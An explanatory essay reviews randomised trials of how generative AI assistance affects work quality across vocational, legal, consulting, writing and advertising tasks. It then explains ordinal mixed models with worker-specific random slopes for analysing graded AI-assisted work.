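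In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues ran a trial with 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools. Everyone did a first task without AI. A random group then received ChatGPT Pro accounts, while the others worked without the internet. One of the three main tasks came from the apprentices' curriculum, and the other two deliberately went beyond it and required the skills of a junior software or network engineer.

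Access to ChatGPT roughly doubled apprentices' scores, raising them by 26 to 31 percentage points of the maximum on the two tasks beyond the curriculum and by up to 44 points on the one within it. Some of this gain came from apprentices who would otherwise have left a task blank, which is a real benefit but different from improving an answer that someone would have written anyway. The BCG score for the shoe tasks excludes this benefit because graders didn't score unanswered questions.

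The trial probably overstates the gain an employer would see, because it compares ChatGPT with no help at all. Working without the internet is normal in German vocational exams, but a technician at work can search the web and read documentation. The data science trial instead measures ChatGPT's benefit over the resources that programmers already use.

### Trials in law

Legal work is a demanding test of AI assistance because a well-written document can still contain a serious mistake. In the first randomised trial in law, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 improved the blind-graded quality of their analysis "only slightly and inconsistently", but it made them much faster.

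Later trials have been more favourable. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, Schwarcz describes a randomised trial of two newer AI techniques. One was retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Schwarcz writes that the evidence on whether lawyers do better with AI "is beginning to turn decisively in AI's favor". In an interview with the American Arbitration Association, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz also describes "real quality gains" and large efficiency gains in this line of research.

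The most realistic of the legal trials lasted three months and involved practising patent attorneys. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, an October 2026 summary by David Autor and Tanya Rodchenko, reports that routine use of AI improved the quality of work "across the board". It also reports that the lawyers' own judgement improved among senior lawyers but not, on average, among junior ones.

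The trial's plan is listed in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Junior and expert lawyers would draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, both with and without AI, at the start and again three months later. Two outside raters would independently score each piece of work without knowing how the lawyer had produced it. These safeguards are valuable because Google, which sells AI models, helped to run the trial.

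The change from slight gains to general ones fits the idea that better AI tools brought legal tasks within AI's capabilities. But the trials also had different participants and tasks. To isolate the effect of newer models, researchers would have to give similar lawyers the same tasks with an old model and a new one.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a far larger trial, with 1,559 judges in 118 courts. Its main result is about how many cases the courts dealt with, which matters greatly in a country with more than two million pending cases. This isn't evidence of higher quality, because judges who decide more cases don't necessarily decide them better.

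### Comparing the size of the gains

A percentage gain on a rating scale depends on where the scale starts, so the gains of about 30% for BCG's consultants with GPT-4 and 18% for Noy and Zhang's writers with GPT-3.5 don't show that GPT-4 helped more. If the BCG graders had made the same judgements on a scale from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, every score would be one point lower. The gain would still be 1.31 points, but the baseline would fall from 4.38 to 3.38 and the percentage gain would rise to 39%.

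Generous grading makes the same gain in points a smaller percentage. In the BCG study, GPT-4 also graded the answers to the shoe tasks. Its grades showed a gain of 1.22 points from access to AI, almost the same as the human graders' did. But it gave the group without AI an average of 7.10, so the gain was only 17%.

Expressing gains in standard deviations avoids this problem because adding or subtracting a point from every score leaves the spread unchanged. The table shows the results of three experiments in standard deviations. The BCG figures are each gain divided by the standard deviation of scores in the group without AI.

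| Work and comparison | Reported gain | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Professional writing, ChatGPT | 18% | 0.45 |
| Average over the shoe tasks, GPT-4 | 1.31 points (29.9%) | 2.9 |
| Average over the shoe tasks, GPT-4 with training | 1.48 points (33.9%) | 3.3 |
| Coherence of the strategy case, GPT-4 | 1.05 points (17.9%) | 0.48 |
| Coherence of the strategy case, GPT-4 with training | 1.47 points (25.1%) | 0.67 |
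| Product proposal, working alone | – | 0.37 |
| Product proposal, working in pairs | – | 0.15, not significant |

The large figures for the shoe tasks aren't comparable with the others. Each consultant's score is an average over up to 18 answers, and averages vary less than single answers because high and low scores partly cancel out. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.45 points. If a consultant's scores on the 18 tasks were unrelated to one another, the standard deviation of single answers would be about √18, or 4.2, times as large. It would then be 1.9 points, and the gain from GPT-4 would be about 0.7 standard deviations. If each consultant did equally well on all the tasks, averaging would not reduce the variation, and the gain would still be 2.9 standard deviations. The gain for a typical single answer lies between these two values.

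The other significant gains in the table are for single pieces of work and range from about a third to two thirds of a standard deviation. They vary much less on this scale than they do as percentages. These figures may understate the gains in true quality because the grades are noisy. In the writing experiment, two graders' scores for the same text had a correlation of only 0.44. If that correlation reflects the share of variation in scores due to real quality, and the researchers measured the gain of 0.45 against the spread of single grades, it would correspond to about 0.68 standard deviations of true quality. If they used averages of three grades instead, it would correspond to about 0.54.

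Right-or-wrong outcomes are easier to interpret in percentage points than in standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on how many people succeed. In the strategy case, correct answers fell by about 0.4 standard deviations with GPT-4 and 0.7 with training, about as much as coherence rose. The scores in the data science and apprentice trials also have a meaningful zero, but a gain of 26 points still depends on how hard the test is, since no tool could have added that much if most people had scored 90% without help.

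### What access leaves open about the amount of use

An access effect is an average over light and heavy users, and very different relationships between use and quality can produce the same average.

Suppose half of the people with access put 20% AI content into their work and the other half put in 80%. Suppose also that the access effect is 0.4 points and that AI content has the same effect on everyone. The invented figures below show three possibilities.

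| How quality changes with AI content | Gain at 20% | Gain at 80% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rises steadily | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| It rises early, then levels off | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It rises early, then falls | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

An access trial would give the same result in all three cases. Yet in the first case the light users should use more AI content, in the second using more would make no difference, and in the third the heavy users should cut back. A larger trial would make the 0.40 estimate more precise but wouldn't help distinguish the three cases.

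People with access to AI vary in how heavily they use it. At Procter & Gamble, many participants kept most of the AI's text in their proposals, while others kept none. Researchers can compare heavy and light users within the group that has access, but these users may also differ in other ways that affect quality. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* makes such a comparison among participants who used the AI assistant. Those who used it for a larger share of the task's components scored higher. The estimate is about 17 times its standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could plausibly arise because the heavier users were more diligent.

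The training at BCG comes closer to a randomised change in how people use AI, since both groups had GPT-4 and only one had the course. It raised the average score on the shoe tasks by a further 0.17 points, and the trained group gave fewer correct answers to the strategy case. But training may change how well people write prompts, how far they trust the answers and how much of the output they use, and comparing grades alone can't separate these effects.

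## What happens when experiments change the amount of AI help

Researchers can learn more about heavier use by randomly assigning the amount or kind of AI help people get. Few experiments do this, and most of these set how much help participants can get but let them decide how much of the AI's text to keep.

### More ideas for a story

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) varied the number of AI ideas that people could request. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned 95 people to write without AI, 100 to a group that could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and 98 to a group that could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing that some of the writers could use AI.

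The ratings covered novelty (how original and unusual a story is) and usefulness (how well the story suits its readers and how likely it is to become a published book). The table shows the gains over stories written without AI.

| AI ideas available | Gain in novelty | Gain in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.21 points (5.4%) | 0.19 points (3.7%) |
| Up to five | 0.31 points (8.1%) | 0.45 points (9.0%) |

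Both scores rise with the number of ideas available, but the returns diminish. Writers allowed one idea requested 0.82 on average, and those allowed five requested 2.55. Dividing the gains by the number of ideas requested gives about 0.25 points of novelty per idea for the first 0.82 ideas and 0.06 per idea for the next 1.73. For usefulness, the figures are 0.23 and 0.15. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that novelty levels off quickly and usefulness more slowly.

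A writer with five AI ideas can use the best one and ignore the rest, so having more ideas doesn't necessarily mean using more AI content. Doshi and Hauser measured how closely each story resembled an AI idea. Compared with stories written without AI, the resemblance was 5.2% higher for writers who could have one idea and 5.0% higher for those who could have five. The measure covers only the first idea each writer requested, so it misses borrowing from later ones. Still, the extra gain with five ideas may have come from choosing among them rather than using more AI material.

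Access to AI ideas also made the stories more alike, just as the BCG consultants with AI produced more similar ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes a smaller experiment, with 97 stories, that again offered people no ideas, one, or up to five. This time the ideas came from 300 plots that a model had written in the roles of ten different characters, to give writers more varied material.

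### Longer suggestions

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) varied the length of the AI's suggestions. In 2023 they recruited 131 people, including staff and patients, through a US university's health system. Each person wrote three argumentative pieces of at least 250 words. They wrote one without AI, one in which they could ask GPT-3 to suggest the next sentence, and one in which they could ask it to suggest the next paragraph. GPT-3 offered up to five suggestions per request, which participants could accept, edit or reject. Two raters graded the pieces from 1 to 7.

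Sentence suggestions lowered the grade by 0.29 points compared with no AI, but giving more help, in the form of paragraph suggestions, raised it by 0.18. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that sentence suggestions broke people's concentration by making them keep switching between writing and judging fragments, while paragraph suggestions gave them a structure to work with.

The form of the AI's influence seems to matter more here than the amount. On a 20-point scale, people rated the AI's influence 5.1 points higher with sentence suggestions than without AI, and 5.9 points higher with paragraph suggestions. The two kinds of suggestions differed by only 0.8 points in rated influence, but by almost half a point in the grade.

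The order of the tasks makes these results less certain. Each person followed one of three orders:

- no AI, then sentences, then paragraphs
- paragraphs, then no AI, then sentences
- sentences, then paragraphs, then no AI

Paragraph suggestions always came either first or straight after sentence suggestions, so part of their benefit could come from practice with the tool. Also, 94 of the 131 people wrote their unaided piece straight after having paragraph suggestions. Dhillon and colleagues think people may have come to rely on the AI and done worse without it. If so, the unaided grades are lower than they would be for people who had never had the tool, and both kinds of suggestion look better than they are. The true gain from paragraph suggestions could then be smaller than 0.18 points, and the true loss from sentence suggestions larger than 0.29.

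### Writing the draft or commenting on it

An AI system can also help without contributing any text. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) studied experts and non-experts writing advertising copy. Some had no AI, some used a language model as a "ghostwriter" to produce the draft, and some used it as a "sounding board" for feedback on their own draft. Chen and Chan then ran the advertisements on social media and counted clicks.

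Feedback improved the non-experts' advertisements and closed the gap with the experts. The ghostwriter didn't significantly help non-experts, and it made the experts' advertisements worse than those they wrote without AI. Based on an analysis of the texts, *Harnessing Abundance* attributes this harm to anchoring, meaning that experts stayed too close to the first version they saw, and the model's drafts steered them towards generic copy. According to the paper, feedback seems to have led non-experts to marketing techniques they wouldn't have found by themselves.

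In this experiment, the version with the most AI text was not the best for either group. But feedback and drafting are different kinds of help, so the results don't show the effect of gradually adding AI text. Clicks also differ from graded quality because they don't depend on a grader's taste for length or polish, but a misleading headline can attract clicks too.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) compares three ways of dividing the work on a story between people and AI, each giving the AI a different share of the creative part. Stories combined more genres as the AI's share grew, from an average of 3.55 with the smallest share to 4.07 with the largest. Mixing more genres doesn't necessarily make a story better, so this isn't evidence that giving the AI a larger share improved the stories.

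The best division of work can differ between parts of one product. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI agent, a model that can carry out steps of a task by itself. The teams produced 11,024 advertisements for a think tank. Teams with an AI agent wrote better text and produced 50% more advertisements per worker, but teams of two people produced better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements on the social network X, better text led to a higher click rate. An employer using these results would give the AI more of the writing and less of the artwork.

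The effect of AI help also depends on the topic. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible benefits and harms of an AI product. AI help improved the lists for a chatbot companion but made little difference for a system that allocates donated kidneys. The researchers think current AI may be of limited use for tasks that need deep expertise, but ten workshops are too few to settle that. Participants used the AI more for sorting ideas and planning responses than for coming up with ideas.

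### Planning before the AI writes

Two trials from 2026 gave everyone AI and varied only how they used it. In the writing experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, 297 people wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work for a consulting client. For the first brief, 153 people used an interface where they entered the message, the reader and the purpose before the AI wrote anything. They then chose from options for structure, analysis and points to consider, and the interface passed their answers to the model. The other 144 had an ordinary chat window beside their document. Everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

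The planning prompts raised the average score by 0.089 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or 0.29 standard deviations. They also slowed the work, which took an average of 28 minutes with the prompts and 16 without them. A firm might reasonably decide that this modest improvement isn't worth the extra 12 minutes.

The prompts look more worthwhile on the second brief. People who had used them for the first brief still scored 0.070 points higher than the others on the second, even though they no longer had the prompts and spent no more time. They also gave the AI clearer goals and broke the task into more steps. A short period of guided use may therefore improve later work without making it slower, at least within the same session.

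These estimates come from GPT-5.4's grades, and human raters saw a larger benefit. On a sample of 107 essays, they scored the group with the planning prompts 0.44 points higher on the first brief and 0.43 higher on the second. GPT-5.4's estimate for the same essays was about 0.07 points on each. Formatting may explain some of the gap, because the human raters saw the original headings and lists while GPT-5.4 graded plain text. But the human raters scored the two groups furthest apart on how feasible the proposals were, which layout seems unlikely to explain. The sample is too small to give a precise figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.72 points for the first brief.

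People who had the prompts rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control, even though their work was better. An employer who chose between the two interfaces based on user satisfaction would probably have picked the one that produced worse briefs.

Kewenig and colleagues also cite research finding that, when people had enough time, they did better work overall if they started a task without free access to a language model. Like the planning prompts, this delays the AI's draft until the person has thought about the problem.

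### A prescribed way of working at Gap Inc.

The trial at Gap Inc. shows what can go wrong when an employer tells people how to use AI. Farach and colleagues divided the 388 employees into pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan on a video call, then ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

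Pairs who had to follow this procedure scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, and pairs who worked as they liked scored 15.6. The difference of 5.0 points is 0.81 standard deviations, and it falls to 3.3 points after adjusting for document length.

The procedure also stopped some pairs from finishing. Each group had 97 pairs, and 93 of those who worked freely produced a document, compared with only 71 of those given the procedure. The 71 pairs that finished may therefore be unusually strong or weak.

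Farach and colleagues dealt with this attrition by trimming the larger group. They assumed that the procedure kept some pairs from finishing but didn't help any pair finish that would otherwise have failed. Under that assumption, about 24% of the documents from the free group came from pairs who wouldn't have finished with the procedure. Nobody knows which documents those are, so the researchers tried both extremes. Removing the highest-scoring 24% shrinks the gap to 3.3 points, and removing the lowest-scoring 24% widens it to 7.0. Documents written with the procedure score lower in both cases, so attrition alone can't explain the result.

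Time of day is a harder problem. All the pairs who worked freely worked in the morning, and all the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues note that time-of-day tiredness typically changes performance by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, much less than the gap they found. But a slow network or tired trainers in the afternoon would also have affected only the pairs with the procedure.

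Even if the procedure did cause the fall, the AI's larger role in drafting may not be the reason. The pairs also had to arrange a call and spend part of their half hour talking, and some never connected. Pairs who couldn't meet averaged 12.3 and those who met and used Copilot together averaged 12.5, compared with 17.2 for the free group. Failed calls therefore don't seem to fully explain the fall, although pairs weren't randomly sorted into these groups.

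Each employee then wrote a response to colleagues' concerns about AI. Those who had worked freely in the morning received ordinary training in Copilot's features. The afternoon group learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it context and going back and forth with it. The afternoon group scored higher on average, 18.1 out of 20 compared with 17.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

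Of the documents submitted, 77% had a perfect score after the thought-partner training, compared with 62% after the ordinary training. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing how many documents had reached the maximum score. Attrition was also worse than on the first task, with only 87 of 194 people in the thought-partner group submitting anything, compared with 123 of 194 in the other group. Trimming gives a range for the difference from 10 percentage points lower to 31 points higher with the thought-partner training, so it may have helped or harmed. As a share of everyone assigned to each group, perfect documents were less common after the thought-partner training, at 35% compared with 39%.

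### When the AI does the whole task

At the limit of heavier use, the AI does all the work. This case matters because a person with AI may do better than the same person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose a worker's reports score 3.0 without AI and 3.6 with it, while the AI's own reports score 4.0. An experiment comparing workers with and without access to AI would show a gain of 0.6 points. It wouldn't show that the worker's changes had lowered the score by 0.4 points compared with leaving the AI's reports alone.

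A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. As Farach and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone, except on tasks that involved creating content, where combining them brought gains. *Collaborating with AI Agents* cites the same meta-analysis as showing that the combination beat people working alone in 85% of studies. Both results can be true because AI alone often does better than people alone.

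In the strategy case at Boston Consulting Group, by contrast, consultants with GPT-4 did worse than consultants without AI, but much better than GPT-4 alone, which got the case wrong.

The share of tasks on which AI does at least as well as a professional has risen quickly. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts compare a model's work with a professional's on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The scores count ties as well as wins, so they overstate how often the model's work was strictly better. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports that the best model at the test's launch in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, while the older GPT-4o scored 12.4%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.9% and the top model reached about 74%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines the GPT-5.2 Thinking result in detail. But many of the experiments on people working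 with AI used GPT-4 or older models, for which a human contribution was much easier to justify.

Newer tests show that the result depends on how hard the tasks are. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores 75.5% on banking, law and consulting tasks that take professionals several hours. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best model scores only 12% on a harder set that includes finance, law and chip design. Like GDPval, neither test measures how much the work would improve if a professional revised it.

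In one advertising experiment in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people preferred the AI's advertisements to human ones 59.1% of the time. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a study by researchers at New York University and Emory University that also tested human images modified by AI. Images that AI created from scratch drew significantly more clicks than those by human experts, but the modified images did not. More AI was better here, unlike in the ghostwriter experiment. However, the AI was editing human work, so the study doesn't show what a designer could have added to the AI's own images.

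### When editing improves a strong draft

An editor improves a draft by fixing its flaws and harms it by spoiling parts that were already good. If every passage matters equally:

net improvement = (flawed passages × share the editor fixes) − (sound passages × share the editor spoils)

The table applies this to invented drafts of 100 passages.

| Flawed passages in the draft | Share of flaws fixed | Share of sound passages spoiled | Net improvement |
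|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 10% | 18 − 7 = 11 |
| 5 | 60% | 10% | 3 − 9.5 = −6.5 |
| 5 | 60% | 1% | 3 − 0.95 ≈ 2 |

The editor in the first two rows has the same skill in both, but improves the weak draft and harms the strong one. This editor improves a draft only when more than one passage in seven is flawed. As models improve and flaws become rarer, editors have to get better at leaving good work alone, as in the last row. This may be why adding a person is more likely to reduce quality when the AI is stronger than the person.

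Some flaws matter far more than others. If fixing a serious error, such as a false legal citation, is worth ten times as much as avoiding a clumsy rewrite, the editor in the second row gains 30 points from fixes and loses 9.5 from spoiled passages. Checking a strong draft for serious errors can be worthwhile even when rewriting it for style is not.

Editors also contribute most when they have information that the model lacks. Farach and colleagues point out that Copilot did not have the employees' knowledge of their organisation. For example, a plan could be fluent and otherwise sensible but assign a job to a team that no longer exists, and only an insider would notice.

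Anchoring has the opposite effect, because people who stay close to a draft leave its flaws in place. They may also contribute little to the draft itself. On the second brief in the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, about 40% of participants pasted the wording of the task into the chat as a prompt. Unless they revised the result heavily, their "human with AI" work was almost entirely the AI's.

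Researchers could test this directly by giving workers AI drafts and having graders score each draft before and after editing, without knowing which version was which. Randomly giving some workers strong drafts and others weak ones would show how good a draft has to be before workers' edits stop improving it.

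## A model for ordinal grades that gives each worker a separate slope

A typical dataset for comparing heavier and lighter AI use has several graded parts of a report from each worker, with a measure of the AI content in each part. The grades are ordinal, parts by the same worker tend to get similar grades, and AI content may help some workers more than others. A cumulative logit mixed model allows for all three.

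### From hidden quality to a grade

The model assumes that each piece of work has a quality that can take any value but that nobody observes directly. On a five-point scale, four thresholds divide this quality into grades. Work below the first threshold gets a 1, work between the first and second gets a 2, and so on up to 5. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so the model can describe a grader who gives 3s freely but saves 5s for exceptional work.

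*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) shows how to calculate the thresholds from the grades. Suppose hidden quality follows a standard bell curve and 10% of the work gets a 1. The first threshold is then −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below that point. If another 15% gets a 2, the second threshold is −0.67, the point with 25% of the curve below it. In practice, software estimates the thresholds and the effects of AI content together.

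The logit version of the model replaces the bell curve with the logistic curve, which has a similar shape and usually gives similar results, but has a simpler link to odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.1 in this case. With the logistic curve, each threshold is the logit of the share of work at or below the corresponding grade, so the thresholds in the example become −2.2 and −1.1.

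AI content and the worker then enter through the hidden quality. For a piece of work by worker *i*:

quality = βx + uᵢ + vᵢx + everything else

Here x is AI content use and β is the average slope, the change in hidden quality for one more unit of AI content. The random intercept uᵢ is how far the worker's usual quality without AI content lies above or below the average. The random slope vᵢ is how far the worker's slope lies above or below β, so the worker's own slope is β + vᵢ. A piece of work gets grade k or lower when its quality is below the threshold θₖ, which gives the model's equation:

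logit P(grade ≤ k) = θₖ − (βx + uᵢ + vᵢx)

The minus sign is there because better work is less likely to get a low grade.

The model assumes that the workers' deviations from the average slope, vᵢ, come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and it estimates that distribution's standard deviation, τ. If τ is zero, every worker has the same slope, and workers differ only in their random intercepts.

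### What a slope of 0.5 means

In the invented example below, x is 0 for a part with no AI content and 1 for a part with 40% AI content. The threshold between grades 3 and 4 is 0.8, and the worker has an average intercept (uᵢ = 0), so the logit of getting a 3 or lower without AI content is 0.8. This is a probability of 69%, which leaves a 31% chance of a 4 or 5.

| AI content and worker's slope | Logit of a 3 or lower | Chance of a 4 or 5 |
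|---|---|---|
| None, any slope | 0.8 | 31% |
| x = 1, average slope of 0.5 | 0.3 | 43% |
| x = 1, slope of 1.3 | −0.5 | 62% |
| x = 1, slope of −0.3 | 1.1 | 25% |

Suppose workers' slopes are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Zero is then 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, so about 11% of workers have negative slopes. More AI content would be associated with better grades on average but worse grades for those workers.

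Researchers usually report a slope as an odds ratio. In the example, the odds of a 4 or 5 rise from 0.45 to 0.74 at the average slope, a ratio of 1.65, which is e raised to the power 0.5. The chance of a 4 or 5 rises from 31% to 43%, an increase of a little over a third, so an odds ratio of 1.65 does not mean that a 4 or 5 is 65% more likely.

The same slope also changes the chance of a good grade by different amounts for different workers. With a slope of 0.5, the chance of a 4 or 5 rises by 3 percentage points for a weak worker with uᵢ = −2 (from 6% to 9%), 12 points for an average worker, and 8 points for a strong worker with uᵢ = 2 (from 77% to 85%), even though the odds ratio is 1.65 for all three. Whether weaker workers benefit more can therefore depend on whether a study measures benefit in log odds, percentage points or average grades.

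For a similar reason, the odds ratio for one worker differs from the odds ratio for a whole workforce. If intercepts vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2, the share of all work that gets a 4 or 5 rises from about 38% to 45%. This is an odds ratio of about 1.4, which is lower than the ratio for one worker because many workers are so strong or so weak that AI content barely changes their chances. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, used the workforce odds ratio when they studied how often clinicians recognised case descriptions as AI-written. An employer setting a policy for all staff would also want the workforce ratio, while a worker deciding how much AI content to use would want the individual one.

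### One shift for every threshold

In this model, AI content has the same slope at every threshold (the proportional-odds assumption). The odds ratio of 1.65 therefore applies to getting at least a 2, to getting a 4 or 5, and to getting a 5. Under this assumption, AI content moves the whole distribution of hidden quality up or down without changing its shape.

The assumption could easily fail for AI-assisted work. A language model may make clumsy reports competent, raising 2s to 3s, without supplying the insight that separates a 5 from a 4. A single slope would then understate the benefit for weak work and overstate it for strong work. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) found a similarly uneven effect in a survey of 829 Americans about whether the government should fund stem-cell research. People with liberal religious beliefs were more likely than moderates to choose "definitely fund" over "probably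 fund", but the two groups differed little in their choices between the lower answers.

Sometimes no single shift can describe the difference. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) imagine asking Marines and college students how often they feel sad. In their example, 60% of the Marines and 36% of the students answer "sometimes" or less often, but 30% of the Marines and 20% of the students answer "always", so which group seems happier depends on where the answers are divided. Grades would show the same pattern if AI content turned some middling reports into excellent ones and others into failures. An average slope near zero would then hide a large change, so the share of work at each grade is worth checking before fitting any model.

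Researchers can check the assumption with the Brant test, or relax it by giving each threshold its own slope. Separate slopes can produce negative probabilities. Suppose the threshold between grades 3 and 4 is 0.8, with a slope of 0.2, and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 2.4, with a slope of 1.2. When x is above 1.6, the model predicts a higher chance of a 5 than of at least a 4, which makes the chance of a 4 negative.

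Bürkner and Vuorre avoid this problem by using other ordinal models when effects differ between grades. One is the sequential model, which treats a grade as a series of steps that the work either passes or fails. It may suit a rubric in which work earns a 4 only if it has met every requirement for a 3.

### Estimating one worker's slope

A manager might want to know which workers do worse with more AI content. Fitting a separate line to each worker's record is a poor way to find out, because a worker with ten graded parts can easily have a negative slope by bad luck. The mixed model instead pulls each worker's slope towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Roughly:

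estimated slope = average slope + weight × (slope from own record − average slope)

weight = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the slope from the worker's own record. Suppose the average slope is 0.5, τ is 0.4, and the slope from one worker's record is −0.7 with a standard error of 0.8. The weight is 0.16 ÷ 0.80 = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.26. The best guess is therefore that AI content goes with better grades for this worker, even though the slope from their own record is negative. If many more graded parts brought the standard error down to 0.2, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate would be −0.46.

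Shrinkage improves the estimate of each worker's slope but misrepresents how slopes vary across the group. If each worker's separate slope has a standard error of 0.8, about 29% of these slopes will be negative, although only 11% of workers really have negative slopes. After shrinkage, only about 0.3% will be negative. To estimate how many workers do worse with more AI content, researchers should use the estimated mean and τ rather than count negative slopes of either kind.

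The model also estimates the correlation between intercepts and slopes. A negative correlation means that workers whose grades are low without AI content tend to have larger slopes. If the correlation were −0.5, for example, a worker whose intercept is one standard deviation below average would have an expected slope of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for a worker one standard deviation above average.

This correlation depends on which level of AI content counts as zero. The intercept is a worker's level where x = 0, so moving zero changes the intercepts. In the example, moving zero to 40% AI content changes the correlation from −0.5 to −0.11, and moving it to 80% makes the correlation positive, though the slopes stay the same. If hardly anyone in a study worked without AI content, the intercepts are also extrapolations and a poor substitute for skill measured before people had the AI.

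### Why the number of workers matters

Differences between workers' slopes make the average slope less certain. If researchers studied a different group of people, they would get a different average even with unlimited graded work from each person. For J workers with similar amounts of work, the variance of the estimated average slope is roughly:

variance from noise in the grades + τ² ÷ J

A model with only random intercepts leaves out most of the second term, so it tends to overstate precision. The table shows this for τ = 0.4 and an invented study in which grading noise alone gives a standard error of 0.10.

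| Study | Standard error from noise alone | Standard error including slope differences |
|---|---|---|
| 30 workers | 0.100 | 0.124 |
| 30 workers, four times as much work from each | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| 120 workers, original amount of work from each | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The last two studies contain the same number of graded parts, but the one with more workers is more precise. With 30 workers, the standard error cannot fall below 0.4 ÷ √30 = 0.073, however much work each does.

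Thirty workers give even less information about τ. Even if researchers knew all 30 slopes exactly and their standard deviation was 0.4, a 95% confidence interval for τ would run from about 0.32 to 0.54. With a mean slope of 0.5, that range would put the share of workers with negative slopes between 6% and 18%.

In real data, each worker's slope is estimated with noise, which makes τ much harder to estimate. If each slope has a standard error of 0.8 and τ is 0.4, the estimated slopes have an expected variance of 0.80, of which 0.64 is noise and only 0.16 is τ². With 30 workers, the standard error of the estimate of τ² is about 0.21, so the data are compatible both with no differences between workers and with a quarter of them having negative slopes. In more than a fifth of such studies, the estimate of τ would be zero. A small study that finds no variation in slopes is therefore weak evidence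 that everyone benefits equally.

### The dispute over random slopes

In 2013 the psycholinguists Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily recommended including every random slope that an experiment's design allows. Leaving one out can make an effect look statistically significant when it's due to the particular people in the study. They advised simplifying the model only if the software failed to find a stable solution.

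Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, agree that leaving out random slopes can cause false positives, but they argue that including all of them can make a model miss real effects when the differences it allows for are tiny or absent. They simulated an experiment in which 50 people respond to 20 items under two conditions, with a true difference of 25 milliseconds between conditions. They varied the standard deviation of the slopes, across both people and items, from 0 to 120 milliseconds. They recommend keeping only the random effects that the data support, and using a lenient test so that the model doesn't become too simple.

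Their own results also support Barr and colleagues' worry. Matuschek and colleagues chose the design so that slope differences would be barely detectable over much of the range. When the slopes have a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, the middle of the range, their differences add about 16 milliseconds of uncertainty to the average effect, compared with about 13 from ordinary noise. Slope differences can thus account for more than half of the uncertainty even when they are hard to detect.

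The two sides also disagree about what it means when the software fails. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, conclude that the usual cause is a model too complex for the data. They find that Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions about likely values, don't solve this if the assumptions are weak. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) questions whether failure is a reliable sign of needless complexity, and lists improvised fixes that researchers use, such as removing slopes at random until the error message disappears, or ignoring the message.

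In 2019, the sociologists Jan Paul Heisig and Merlin Schaeffer argued that researchers who test whether a characteristic of a group changes a slope should always let that slope vary between groups. In studies of AI use, the "group" is one worker's graded parts, and the characteristic could be the worker's prior skill. A study of 30 workers with 40 parts each has 1,200 grades but only 30 values of prior skill. Without a random slope, the model treats the 1,200 grades as far more evidence about how prior skill changes the slope than they are.

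A model may need random slopes for tasks as well as for workers, because AI content could help with a market overview but harm a forecast. This choice mattered in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), which reports experiments on language models. Its planned analysis gave each test item its own intercept but not its own slope, and it confirmed the main hypothesis. Adding a slope for each item was the only robustness check that went against that result.

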